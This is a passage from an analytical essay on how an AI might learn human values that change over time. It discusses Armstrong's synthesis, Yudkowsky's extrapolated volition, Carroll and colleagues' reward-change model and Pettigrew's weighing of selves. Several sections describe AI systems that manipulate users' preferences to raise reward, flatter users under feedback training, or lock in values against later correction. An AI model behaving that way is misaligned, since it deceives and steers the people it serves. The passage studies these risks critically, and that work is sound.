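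Armstrong didn't think there was a "true essence of human value" that would guarantee success, and he had always said that people would have to construct the utility function. But he became less willing to settle the method in advance. The 2019 procedure combines basic preferences by default and then uses meta-preferences to adjust their weights. In 2022 he told AXRP that one could either extend people's low-level values to new situations and then try to fit them within their meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences and extend the low-level values to match.

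For the generous man, starting at the bottom might mean extending his habit of giving money to the poor, perhaps to giving away time, and then asking whether this satisfies his wish to be more generous. Starting at the top would mean deciding what generosity requires in the new world and changing his preferences to fit. He could become a different person depending on which approach is used. Armstrong said that nobody really knew which approach would work better, that some might fail immediately, and that experiments would help more than theory in finding out.

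## What does the synthesis do when values change later?

Armstrong's procedure gives an AI a utility function for one person, but her values may change after the AI has computed it. In 2018 Armstrong had the AI look ahead and average over the values she might come to hold. In 2019 he had it take a snapshot of her preferences at roughly one moment. An AI that used a snapshot of Parfit's Russian at twenty-five would give the land to the peasants, but one that averaged over his later life might not.

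### Averaging over natural futures

The averaging over imagined futures in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* applies to every value the person holds, not only to questions she has never considered. The AI follows the weight of each value through those futures, counting later days for less than earlier ones, and averages the results:

expected weight(v) = sum over natural futures h of probability(h) × discounted future weight of v in h

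This expected weight replaces the present weight in the sum that produces the utility function.

Armstrong leaves out futures in which she never forms an opinion about v, since they contain no evidence of what she would think. He also leaves out futures in which the AI has steered her, so that her values develop "naturally" in the rest. The remaining futures need not be possible. For example, a man may want to be slim only because he expects it to make him healthier and happier. The AI can test this by imagining him miraculously becoming slim without those benefits, or getting the benefits without becoming slim.

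The result in the liposuction example depends heavily on the word "naturally". The man opposes the operation if he first reads the "lazy" description of it, but not if he first reads the "efficient" one. Armstrong gives no numbers, so this calculation keeps the earlier weights of 50 for bacon and 35 for slimness, with the same diminishing returns. The best diet scores about 64 without the operation, while having the operation gives him the full 85. So the AI will rule out the operation only if his objection has a weight above about 21.

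Suppose the "lazy" description would give his objection a weight of 60 and the "efficient" one would give it 0. If each description appears in half of the natural futures, the average weight is 30 and the AI rules out the operation. If the "lazy" description appears in only 30% of them, the average is 18 and the AI recommends the operation; the recommendation changes at about 34%.

Nothing about the man determines the right percentage, because he has no opinion yet. The AI could estimate which description he would be more likely to meet in a world without the AI, but then what he wants would depend partly on a clinic's advertising budget. It could choose the most neutral description, but somebody would have to decide which one that is. Either way, the AI would be filling in the definition of natural futures that Armstrong left open.

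The same definition also has to separate endorsed revision from drift, because the 2018 procedure contains no other test for this. Armstrong counted it as an advantage that the average reflects predictable changes in a person's values. He imagined a man who thinks of himself as disciplined and gives slimming a high weight. The AI predicts that the man will find slimming unpleasant, give up, and come to see himself as someone who accepts his weaknesses, so it gives slimming a low expected weight. Armstrong compared this to losing one's faith or changing one's politics, which is what the young Russian fears.

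Suppose the Russian's socialism has a weight of 80 until he is forty-five and then falls to 0 for good, and the AI calculates its expected weight when he is twenty-five. If the AI counts a day ten years away half as much as today, the expected weight is 60. If it counts a day forty years away half as much, the expected weight is about 23. Nobody has manipulated him, so these futures are natural in Armstrong's sense, and the AI would give his ideals less weight while he is young because it expects him to abandon them later. His wish to be protected from his older self would not help much, because the older man doesn't share that wish and the AI would give it less weight too.

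Armstrong's text contains a way out. He says the slimming result holds in futures where people can't control how their own values change, and he lets the AI include futures in which a person changes himself in the direction he wants. In those futures, the Russian would strengthen his socialism, and its expected weight would stay near 80. The definition of the natural futures therefore determines whether the fading counts against his ideals, so choosing a definition means favoring either the young man's values or the older man's.

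Sometimes a value has to change because it rests on a false belief. Armstrong's example is someone who thinks it is fine to eat pigs but wrong to defile the human body with liposuction, because humans have souls and pigs don't. If he stops believing in souls, he might decide that the ability to think and suffer is what matters and give up pork, or decide that there is nothing to defile and welcome every enhancement. He might also keep both opinions and defend them as natural and traditional, which Armstrong says people often do. The AI is supposed to learn from the natural futures which of these changes he would want.

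*Science-informed normativity* (2022) uses a similar example to argue that present standards of rationality can rule out some changes. Most people would call it irrational to keep valuing people's souls after concluding that "souls" are not a meaningful concept. That seems right, but it wouldn't help the AI here, because all of the man's options drop the soul. The essay also points out that people's concepts improve over time, so a test built on today's standards might need revising.

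### An average that nobody holds

Averaging causes a different problem when a person's possible future values differ widely. Suppose a value is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0 or 100. The AI sets the weight to 50, so in either future the person will disagree with the AI about what she wants.

If the Russian is equally likely to remain a socialist who cares only about the peasants or to become a landowner who cares only about his estate, the AI will look for a compromise, such as giving away half of the land. This has some merit as a hedge, since he will get half of what he wants whichever man he becomes. But neither the socialist nor the landowner would choose it, and the young man, who had a definite view, didn't ask for a hedge.

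Armstrong thinks it is reasonable for someone to want her values to match those the AI is pursuing. An AI that took this wish seriously would have a reason to push her values towards 50. Armstrong notes that this might not always be possible and that she might find it dubious. Pushing her in this way when she has not accepted it is manipulation.

He also says that the 50/50 case doesn't rule out moral growth. If somebody can define the natural futures, the AI can let a person grow. The difficulty comes when she also wants the AI to follow her later values, because it has to act before it knows what they are.

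### A snapshot

The 2019 agenda avoids these problems by not considering future preferences. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that under enough pressure a person's future preferences could be almost anything, so he could become a Nazi or a saint. He would not endorse the Nazi's preferences and might endorse the saint's, but he judges both by his present criteria, so he thought the AI might as well start from his present preferences.

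He was still willing to average present preferences with "reasonable" future ones, if somebody could define "reasonable". This is close to the 2018 answer, which also lacked that definition. He added that if a synthesis of present preferences avoids disaster, the average will too. That follows only if the definition of "reasonable" already excludes disastrous changes.

If the snapshot covers a short period, the AI may mistake a momentary urge for a lasting preference. For example, a snapshot of a single evening might show Frankfurt's unwilling addict in the middle of a craving. A longer period leaves more room for manipulation and drift, and twenty years would include most of the Russian's change of heart.

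Armstrong also expected that people's values would soon stop changing. He thought that once people could edit their own minds, they would stop their values from changing, if only to protect themselves from manipulation, and that utility functions are more stable under this kind of self-modification than other sorts of preferences. He therefore preferred to build a stable synthesis from the start rather than build an unstable one and let it change until it settled. The case for the snapshot depends heavily on this forecast about an ability people don't have yet. If people's values keep changing, the AI's function will stay the same and stop matching them.

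For the Russian, the result depends on when the AI takes its snapshot of his preferences. A snapshot at twenty-five gives the land to the peasants, and the AI would treat his later request as a departure from his preferences. A snapshot at forty-five lets him keep the estate. The agenda also allows for an AI that keeps learning for many years while a person's views change, given a good definition of what it means for the AI to influence what it learns. But if that AI updates its function every year, it will serve the young man until his ideals fade and then serve the older one, which is what the young man signed his document to prevent.

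### Yudkowsky's alternative

An older proposal gives people's wishes about change much more control. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI should also extrapolate people's wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". So before working out what someone would want, it would work out which of their desires they would want it to consider.

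Yudkowsky's example is a man called Fred who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI can look into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, that his stated reason is a rationalisation, and that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and the AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. The AI therefore leaves the murder out of what Fred really wants.

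In Armstrong's 2019 procedure, Fred's disapproval of hatred would lower the weight of his wish to kill, but a strong enough wish would keep some weight. Armstrong also gave less authority to the imagined improved self. He argued that the conditions Yudkowsky describes are very unlike normal life, so the preferences someone would have under them are not directly relevant to what she prefers now. They matter only to the extent that she already wishes her preferences were more like those.

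Yudkowsky knew that extrapolating people's wishes a long way was risky, and he described three quantities that should make the AI more careful. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as with someone who won't want a banana if he gets one and will complain if he doesn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person's present self. All three weaken the AI's reasons to bring something about faster than they weaken its reasons to prevent something. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons no one today can understand. The AI shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

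This treats the 50/50 case better than averaging does. When people's future choices are unpredictable, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave their options open and wait for them to decide. If the uncertainty was too great, he wanted it to call a programmer or shut itself down safely. But waiting isn't neutral for the Russian, because if the AI leaves the estate alone until his views settle, the decision falls to his later self, who may be the landowner.

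Yudkowsky's scheme concerns humanity as a whole, so it would not normally deal with one man's estate. Applying it to the Russian alone would at least raise the useful question of why his ideals fade. If he learns something about farming that a student could not know, "knew more" supports the change. If he merely grows comfortable, the change goes against the man he wished to be, and the AI has a reason to leave it out. Parfit doesn't say which happens, and a real case would probably involve both.

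The safeguards are less secure than they look. Yudkowsky called the three quantities ad hoc. Later in the same essay, he decided that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs before acting might not belong in its starting design, because they could make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He wanted people's wishes to be able to rewrite the whole procedure. Under the 2019 agenda, they can't, because meta-preferences may adjust the synthesis only in specified ways, so that the AI always reaches an answer.

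### Chains of approved steps

Armstrong's main objection to this kind of extrapolation, made in *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, concerns the rule an AI uses to decide when to stop extrapolating someone's values. As Armstrong reads Yudkowsky's scheme, the process stops when the idealised person no longer sees any need to change. Armstrong calls such a rule local because it concerns only the state in which the process stops, not where it began or how it got there. The lotus-eaters of Greek myth meet the rule because they are too contented to want anything else. So do Nick Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers", who hand over their mental abilities to automated systems one at a time until nobody is left to object.

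Armstrong illustrated the danger with a character he called Mahatma Armstrong, a story he retold to the Future of Life Institute. The character begins as someone who wants to be more compassionate. Each improved version of him wants to be more compassionate still, extends his concern to more things, and approves of the next version. Eventually he values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and he removes the humans because they damage mountains. The original Armstrong character would be appalled by this final version.

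He compared this to a game in which two players each name a number. Suppose they both start at 100, both receive the lower of the two numbers in euros, and whoever named the lower one gets two euros extra. (Armstrong's wording pays the higher player the number he named, but then that player could go back up to 100.) If one player drops to 99, he gets 101 instead of 100. The other now gets 99, so he drops to 98 and gets 100. Each move gains the mover one euro. Greedy, short-sighted players will go on like this until one is at 0 and the other at 1, and their combined payoff has fallen from 200 euros to two.

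A commenter objected that values can change a great deal without becoming bad. He valued nature, literature and democracy, among other things, but would not mind if his descendants replaced them all with something he couldn't understand, so long as they were happy and didn't suffer much. On this view, change is a problem when it violates the meta-preferences that protect certain values. Another commenter pointed out that a future that kept alternating between lotus-eating and mindless outsourcing would never settle but would be about as bad as either, so people's objection to such futures cannot be that change stops.

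These objections are right about what is bad, but they don't make local rules safer. Mahatma Armstrong goes wrong because the process never compares his values with the ones he started with, and that would be true even if his values never stopped changing.

Armstrong's preferred remedy is to penalise the process for moving too far from its starting point. He admits that a person's initial values have no precise definition, but thinks we can still say that some values are further from them than others. A being that wants only paperclips is very far away, one that wants only money is quite far, and a world in which recognisable humans do recognisably human things is much closer.

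The discussion produced one possible measure of distance. If U and V are two utility functions, the distance from U to V is the loss, by the standard of U, when an agent that maximises V replaces one that maximises U:

d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U)

Here E_V(U) means how well U does when V is in charge. Suppose the young Russian's function gives 100 points if the peasants receive all the land and 0 if they receive none. A later self who keeps everything is at a distance of 100, one who gives away 95% of the land is at a distance of 5, and one who loses his taste for hunting but still gives away all the land is at a distance of 0. This partly answers the commenter who said that far is not the same as bad, because changes that the original person doesn't care about add no distance. But the measure requires a utility function for the young man, so the AI can't use it to construct one.

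The penalty would also hold back changes that people later regard as progress. Yudkowsky imagined Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would have welcomed the end of slavery, but he thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Armstrong told one commenter that if a destination is good, people should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable. The reactions of the Americans of 1800 would be a counterexample. Armstrong could reply that the America of 2000 is not far from their values if the AI measures from the principle that all men are created equal. So the remedy depends on which of a person's present values the AI measures from, and people's reactions often conflict with their principles.

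Armstrong also proposes removing the AI's ability to rig or influence the process. He says this is only a partial measure, because it replaces a deliberate push with a random walk. It would not help the Russian, whose ideals fade without anyone pushing.

Other people suggest constraints, such as forbidding the AI to coerce anyone or limiting it to relaxed conversation. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define "coercion" or "relaxed conversation" without first solving much of the original problem. He also points out that people rarely change each other's core values by talking, but a very capable AI might. That seems a good reason not to rely on constraints alone, though a ban on obvious coercion would still rule out some of the worst ways an AI could change people's values.

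In the interview, Armstrong also suggested changing what the idealised self wants. The AI could look for what the original person, the idealised person and the further idealised person would *all* think good, rather than only what the latest version would approve of. This would have stopped Mahatma Armstrong, because the first version never agreed to value rocks as much as humans. It would also give the young Russian a permanent say over his later selves.

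### Room for growth

Many people want their values to improve, and a fixed utility function seems to leave no room for that. Armstrong wrote in 2018 that someone whose values hadn't changed since age eighteen would probably deserve pity, and that no change since age five would be cause for serious worry. He said that with full control over his own values, he would allow some slack and moral progress but keep them from moving too far from where they began.

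The 2019 agenda describes several kinds of growth that a fixed function permits. People can become more skilled, more powerful and better informed. Learning facts can also look like moral learning, because people don't clearly separate their ultimate aims from their means. If someone wants to be an anarchist provided that anarchism makes humanity flourish, evidence about anarchism can change her politics without changing that underlying wish. Jobs, contracts and alliances can change behaviour too, as when someone who does public relations for a party repeats its views. If an AI combined everyone's preferences roughly equally, society could make moral progress without any individual's preferences changing.

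These are mostly ways of getting the appearance or the benefits of growth while the underlying values stay the same. Armstrong admitted this when he considered a setting that would gradually make a person's values less selfish. He thought it felt like a cheat, because she would already know what her final values would be and would only be reaching them more slowly. This criticism seems too harsh for someone like the man who wants to become more generous. He may care about becoming generous through his own efforts, and those efforts aren't pointless just because he knows the result in advance.

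Armstrong's other idea was to let values change within certain defined areas. Somebody would have to define these areas carefully to prevent a random walk, but he thought the main difficulty was efficiency. An agent usually satisfies its present values better if they never change, because a successor with different values will use some of its resources for other things. So an efficient AI would tend to remove any freedom to change unless something strongly supported it. It could even preserve the possibility of change and make sure that nobody ever used it. To prevent this, the synthesis has to treat the process of moral learning as valuable in itself and worth some loss on everything else.

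When a commenter made a similar argument about the downside of drift, Armstrong agreed but noted that many people seem to value letting their values drift somewhat. That preference could outweigh the downside if it is strong enough. But the agenda doesn't explain how much weight to give the preference, or how the AI would tell moral learning from a random change that feels like learning. Armstrong thought these considerations had to be designed into the synthesis because he didn't expect the ordinary procedure to produce them. He told the Future of Life Institute that his account left out some of what he would mean by moral improvement, and called the gap a large hole.

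### Lock-in

In 2019, Wei Dai worried that Armstrong's scheme would cause lock-in, meaning that it would fix values in a form that later reflection could no longer correct. His worry began with the metaethical question of whether any moral claims are true independently of what people think. Suppose there is a true moral theory, such as total hedonic utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure after subtracting the pain. Armstrong's compromises might then devote only a small fraction of the universe's resources to what that theory values, which Dai thought would be a terrible outcome. He did not claim to know that such a theory was true, but he wanted to avoid plans that assumed it wasn't.

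Lukas Gloor, who also writes about metaethics, guessed that Dai would rather teach AIs metaphilosophy, meaning how to do philosophy well, so that they could improve the procedure. Gloor thought this sounded more robust, but he asked how anyone would know they had found the right way to do it. He argued that people eventually have to hand over control to a framework or procedure for reflection that they have specified in advance, and it wasn't obvious to him that Armstrong's view was far from that point.

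Dai answered that there was some small hope of finding an approach to metaphilosophy that most philosophically sophisticated people would see as clearly right. He noted that the methods of mathematics and science were probably confusing once, and now almost everyone agrees on them. Failing that, he wanted global coordination, so that competition to build powerful AI would not force people to lock in their values before they had solved the problem. He thought nobody would need a scheme like Armstrong's if there were no race.

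Gloor makes a strong case that no one can avoid choosing a starting procedure, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that his own scheme needs one. But some starting procedures are easier for people to correct later than others, and Dai's objection is mainly about that difference. If someone is still working out her values, a snapshot captures them before she has finished.

Dai also thought that many people's meta-preferences were terrible, and that if moral truths exist, a scheme would need some "metaphilosophical paternalism", which Armstrong's lacked. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences than to their meta-preferences, and that he was working on the problem of people who are ignorant but confident. The AI might then lock in better values, but it would still lock them in. Armstrong was also open to different people having different moral truths,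 so varied results troubled him less than they troubled Dai.

Dai then asked whether the AI would have to learn to do philosophy to follow William MacAskill's preference for working out his values that way. Armstrong said that one could run a simulation of MacAskill until the simulated MacAskill thought he had found a good method. But Armstrong's own procedure would more likely produce something that MacAskill could see the point of, though it would have some ad hoc features and not fit together as he would like. Armstrong considered this result adequate, but it's hard to see how it could be for someone whose strongest wish is to keep thinking.

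*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* quotes a historical version of the worry, in which the Romans lock in their morals 2,000 years ago. The passage's conclusion is that people today should aim for a future that is great "on its own terms" and not by present opinions. A sceptical reader asked whether this assumed that futures have some essence of goodness apart from any human evaluation. The question is fair, because modern people judge the Roman case by modern values, and the Romans would have judged it differently.

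The older Russian could use the Roman argument himself. He is living in the future that his younger self tried to control, and he is presumably glad that the young man couldn't fix his opinions as well as his estate. The young man could answer that a person can decline as well as improve. But even his legal document could be revoked, though only with his wife's consent. If an AI takes one snapshot of people's values and never updates it, nobody can revoke it.

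## Whose judgement counts: the person before the change, during it, or after it?

Armstrong's snapshot uses a person's values at one moment to judge everything that happens to him afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what follows from each of the alternatives. It begins with a lower-stakes version of the Russian's problem, in which Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food.

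Alice's story is more complicated than Parfit's because the assistant can cause the change itself. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up content, but the Alice who gave the first instruction might be horrified.

### A model in which the reward function can change

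Researchers usually model an AI's decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The AI looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

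- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that the person gives to a step when he judges it from cognitive state θ

A cognitive state includes anything about a person that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The category is this broad because current methods of learning rewards from human feedback can't reliably separate a preference from a passing mood.

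Under the transition rule T, the AI's action can affect the person's next cognitive state. With the family of reward functions, we can ask how someone in one cognitive state would judge a step that happens while he is in another. For example, the young Russian can judge what happens to the land when he is fifty.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob now gives 10 points to each step at which the AI does nothing and −100 to each step at which it shows him conspiracy theories. Exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would give −100 to the AI doing nothing and 100 to it showing him the theories. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his old self. No policy is best by both reward functions, so the case is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to choose a rule for scoring whole courses of events. Carroll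 and colleagues compare eight such rules, which they call notions of alignment.

The Russian's case fits the same form, with invented numbers. Suppose he inherits the land at thirty, and a steward must then decide whether to give it to the peasants permanently. The man has socialist values until he is forty-five, then a landowner's values until he dies at seventy-five. While he is a socialist, he scores each year 1 if the peasants have the land and −1 if he has it. After that, he reverses the scores. The table gives Bob's totals over three steps and the Russian's over forty-five years, assuming for now that the steward can't affect the man's values.

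| Notion of alignment | Whose reward function scores each step | Bob: do nothing / influence | Russian: give / keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | 30 / 100 | −15 / 15 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The same, but the AI may not alter the course of his values | 30 / forbidden | −15 / 15 |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | 10 / −100 | 1 / −1 |
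| Initial reward | The person's at the start | 30 / −300 | 45 / −45 |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | 30 / 300 | −45 / 45 |
| Natural shifts reward | The one he would have had without the AI | 30 / −300 | −15 / 15 |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every one he could come to have, each with a veto | Do nothing | Whatever counts as doing nothing |

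### The person at the time

An AI that maximises real-time reward can raise the total by changing how the person judges, even though the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Showing Bob conspiracy theories loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, which beats doing nothing from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for simple cases with two reward functions, where the change is permanent and nothing happens by chance. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to maximising real-time reward, because they score each recommendation by the user's immediate reaction.

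The AI may even do something that the person opposes both before and after it changes him. In another of their examples, someone gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, and after being influenced he would give them 25 and 20. He prefers inaction either way, but over three steps constant inaction earns 15 points, while influencing him twice and then stopping earns 45, because he gives higher scores once he has changed.

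A defender could say that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 is not negative enough. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own numbers to match, and this escalation would never end.

Under real-time reward, the decision depends on the Russian's life expectancy. His landowner values win because he holds them for longer than he held his socialist ones, but if he died before sixty, the peasants would get the land. If the steward *can* affect his values, it does best by making sure it has only one set of them to satisfy. It could keep his socialism alive and give the land away, or hurry his disillusionment and keep the estate. Both plans score 45, though the young man would welcome the first and dreads the second.

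Constrained real-time reward removes this incentive by requiring the person's values to follow their baseline, the course they would take without the AI. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy this constraint allows is to do nothing. The steward would have to let the young man's ideals fade even if the young man had asked for help keeping them.

Myopic reward keeps the AI from planning to change a person for the sake of later reward. It fails when influence is rewarded immediately, as with clickbait, which gets a click now and leaves the user disillusioned. It also protects Bob only before he changes, because a myopic AI that first met him as a conspiracy theorist would keep supplying him with conspiracy theories. The Russian gets his wish at thirty, but only because the steward considers nothing beyond that year. If the question first came up when he was forty-six,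 the same steward would keep the estate.

### The person at the start or the end

Carroll and colleagues show that an AI that follows a person's initial wants can still have a reason to change them. In one of their examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he doesn't pursue it. An AI could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate it. An AI that maximises his initial reward function makes him a poet and keeps him at it, even though he would by then score each step −10.

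Initial reward can also lock a person in. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the AI first met him, it would keep him one, and if he recovered it would draw him back. Relearning his reward function from time to time might not help, because a locked-in Bob would say he wants to stay as he is. For the Russian, initial reward gives the same result as a snapshot taken in his youth.

Final reward relies on the person's judgement in hindsight, on the theory that judgement generally improves with time. But an AI that can influence the person can shape the judgement used to evaluate it. Bob's AI would do so even with only one step to plan for. Derek's would push him to write poetry at every step except the last, then stop, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of the whole miserable career. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback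 resembles final reward, since people rate a response after reading it, and suggest this may help explain why chatbots flatter people. The comparison depends on simplifying assumptions, which they state, so it shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

Under final reward, the steward keeps the Russian's estate. His final preferences are those of a landowner, and they are used to evaluate every year, including the fifteen when he was a socialist. A steward that could influence him would score equally well by keeping him a socialist for life.

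### The person without the AI

The "natural shifts" reward scores each step by the values the person would have had at that point if the AI had done nothing. This leaves room for people to change on their own, and the AI gains nothing by changing the values it is judged by. It still lets the AI make Derek a poet, because without the AI he would have stayed ambitious. It also gives up on the AI helping anyone improve beyond their baseline, which is a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapist.

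In the Russian's case, this rule has the same weakness as Armstrong's natural futures. The fading of his ideals is part of his baseline, so his thirty years as a landowner outweigh his fifteen as a socialist.

With privileged reward, the designer avoids all of this by picking one reward function and using it throughout. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in this group, along with methods that try to correct for cognitive biases in people's reports. They don't object if the designer picks well, but how to pick well is the original problem. Even then, the AI may push the person away from the chosen reward function, as happens when a designer privileges Derek's ambition.

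### Everyone who might object

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal asks for the agreement of every reward function that the person could come to have. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of the policy, judged throughout from cognitive state θ. ParetoUD then picks a policy from this set that nobody could improve for one reward function without making it worse for another. It works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Either career would suit the person that Taylor became by following it, and both of those people, like Taylor now, think that being stuck is worst. So the AI may encourage either.

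The test resembles one that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a nudge could meet this standard by manipulating people's preferences, so he asked that people approve of it both before and after.

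Bob's old self vetoes everything except inaction, and most real disagreements would probably end the same way. In the Russian's case, the socialist vetoes any move that favours the landowner, and the landowner vetoes any move that favours the socialist, so the steward can only do nothing. The peasants then get the land if the man has already signed a document that gives it away automatically, but not if the steward has to act to give it away. The outcome therefore depends on what counts as inaction, which Carroll and colleagues admit can be hard to say in practice.

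Another drawback, which they don't dwell on, is that Θ includes every cognitive state the AI could bring about, even those that will never occur if it behaves well. Suppose Bob would like the AI to recommend science documentaries, but would hate them if he became a conspiracy theorist. That hypothetical Bob can veto the documentaries, and an AI that could turn Bob into more kinds of people would face more vetoes.

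### What the numbers leave out

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which would energise her. When tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants to be nudged even when she is tired.

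Many people who would have the AI leave Bob alone would let it nudge Diana. The rewards and transitions are identical in the two stories, so any rule that uses only these must treat Bob and Diana the same way. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right answer, if there is one, may not be identifiable from the structure of the problem. They accept that a more complete model could in principle include whatever makes the cases different, but doubt that anyone could elicit all of it in practice.

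The missing fact may be how each person regards the change. Diana on her couch may well wish that she were someone who gets up, whereas Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. If so, her preference about value change gives the AI a reason to favour her energised reward function, and Bob's gives it a reason not to favour the conspiracy theorist's. The model can't represent such reasons directly, because R_θ(s, a, s′) scores the world and the AI's action, not the move from one cognitive state to another. People can object to being influenced only by giving the influencing action a low score. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate such moves, in the form R_θ(s, θ_t, a, s′, θ_{t+1}).

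The limitation matters more for the Russian than for Bob, because the Russian's ideals fade while the steward does nothing, which leaves him no influencing action to rate poorly. The model can represent his wish for the land but not his wish to remain a socialist, unless the designer describes the outside world in enough detail to reveal what he values in each state.

Even with richer reward functions, we would still have to decide whose meta-preferences count, because meta-preferences also belong to a particular cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues summarise an answer that the economist David George gave in 2001. He argued that usually only people's first-order preferences change, and that even when their second-order preferences change as well, the two needn't move together. Second-order preferences can then serve as a fixed point for judging the change. This works for a smoker who goes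 on wishing that she didn't want to smoke. It would also work for the Russian if he were ashamed in middle age of having lost his ideals. But if he now thinks his younger self was a fool and is glad to have changed, both levels have moved together and no fixed point remains.

### Changes that aren't discoveries

One way to avoid choosing between the selves is to assume that the person's values never changed and he only learned what he had wanted all along. The AI could then treat his whole history as evidence about those fixed desires and aim to satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept this approach as a partial solution in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. An AI could allow for someone who is finding out what he enjoys, or who wants something only because of a false belief. With a good enough model of how people reason, it might even infer what someone would want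 after thinking harder.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that serving a person's better-informed preferences fails as a rule for what they call genuine value change. People's values can drift, and their preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. People can also change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art form until they appreciate it or by adopting a new way of life that transforms them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that in such cases the later preferences are in no sense more informed or more rational than the earlier ones, so an AI can't choose between them on that basis. If it serves the current preferences, it has the incentive to manipulate that Carroll and colleagues describe. To avoid manipulation, it would need an account of which changes are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think anyone has an obvious one.

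Assuming that the Russian's underlying desires never changed turns the choice between his selves into a choice between stories about him. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that explanations of behaviour that appeal to changing tastes are usually empty. Someone who agrees with them could say that the Russian always cared most about comfort, and that socialism required no sacrifice while he owned nothing. But another story fits just as well, in which he always cared most about justice and comfort clouded his judgement. The two stories imply that different people should get the land, and Mindermann and Armstrong's proof implies that his behaviour can't show which story is right.

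### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew accepts that the selves differ and asks how to combine them. His book *Choosing for Changing Selves* grew out of a long period of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, explains that in such decisions he should treat himself as a kind of corporate entity, made up of past, present and future selves with different values. If a person is a group, he can use the methods that economists use to combine the judgements of a group:

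group utility of an outcome = sum over selves i of w_i × U_i(outcome)

The weights w_i add up to one. The person multiplies each outcome's group utility by the probability they now give that outcome, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Pettigrew uses only present probabilities because he thinks a person's present beliefs, if defensible, already take account of their earlier ones.

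If the Russian has two selves, and each gives 1 to the outcome it wants and −1 to the other, then he should give the land away if the young self's weight is above one half. On Pettigrew's account, rationality requires only that the weights add up to one, but Pettigrew offers further considerations that make some weights more reasonable than others. The most important comes from Parfit's idea of psychological connections. A self that shares more of a person's present memories and values should get more weight, which protects people from becoming alienated from their choices and from dropping their values as soon as others would be easier to satisfy. Pettigrew also gives weight to past selves if the person now justly benefits from their sacrifices.

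Pettigrew's own test case is close to Parfit's. Fernando can now join a pension scheme that will donate 10% of his payments to effective charities, but he can never leave it. He wants to join, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew says Fernando should join. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the part of his theory about rationality can't support this verdict, because it permits any weights. She adds that the argument from connectedness proves too much, because it also implies that Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and knows she will prefer charity when she retires, should bind herself to the portraits.

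Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's framework allows this weighting, but it also allows many others. Burri therefore doubts that the framework can give much practical guidance, though she doesn't expect any work in decision theory to do much better.

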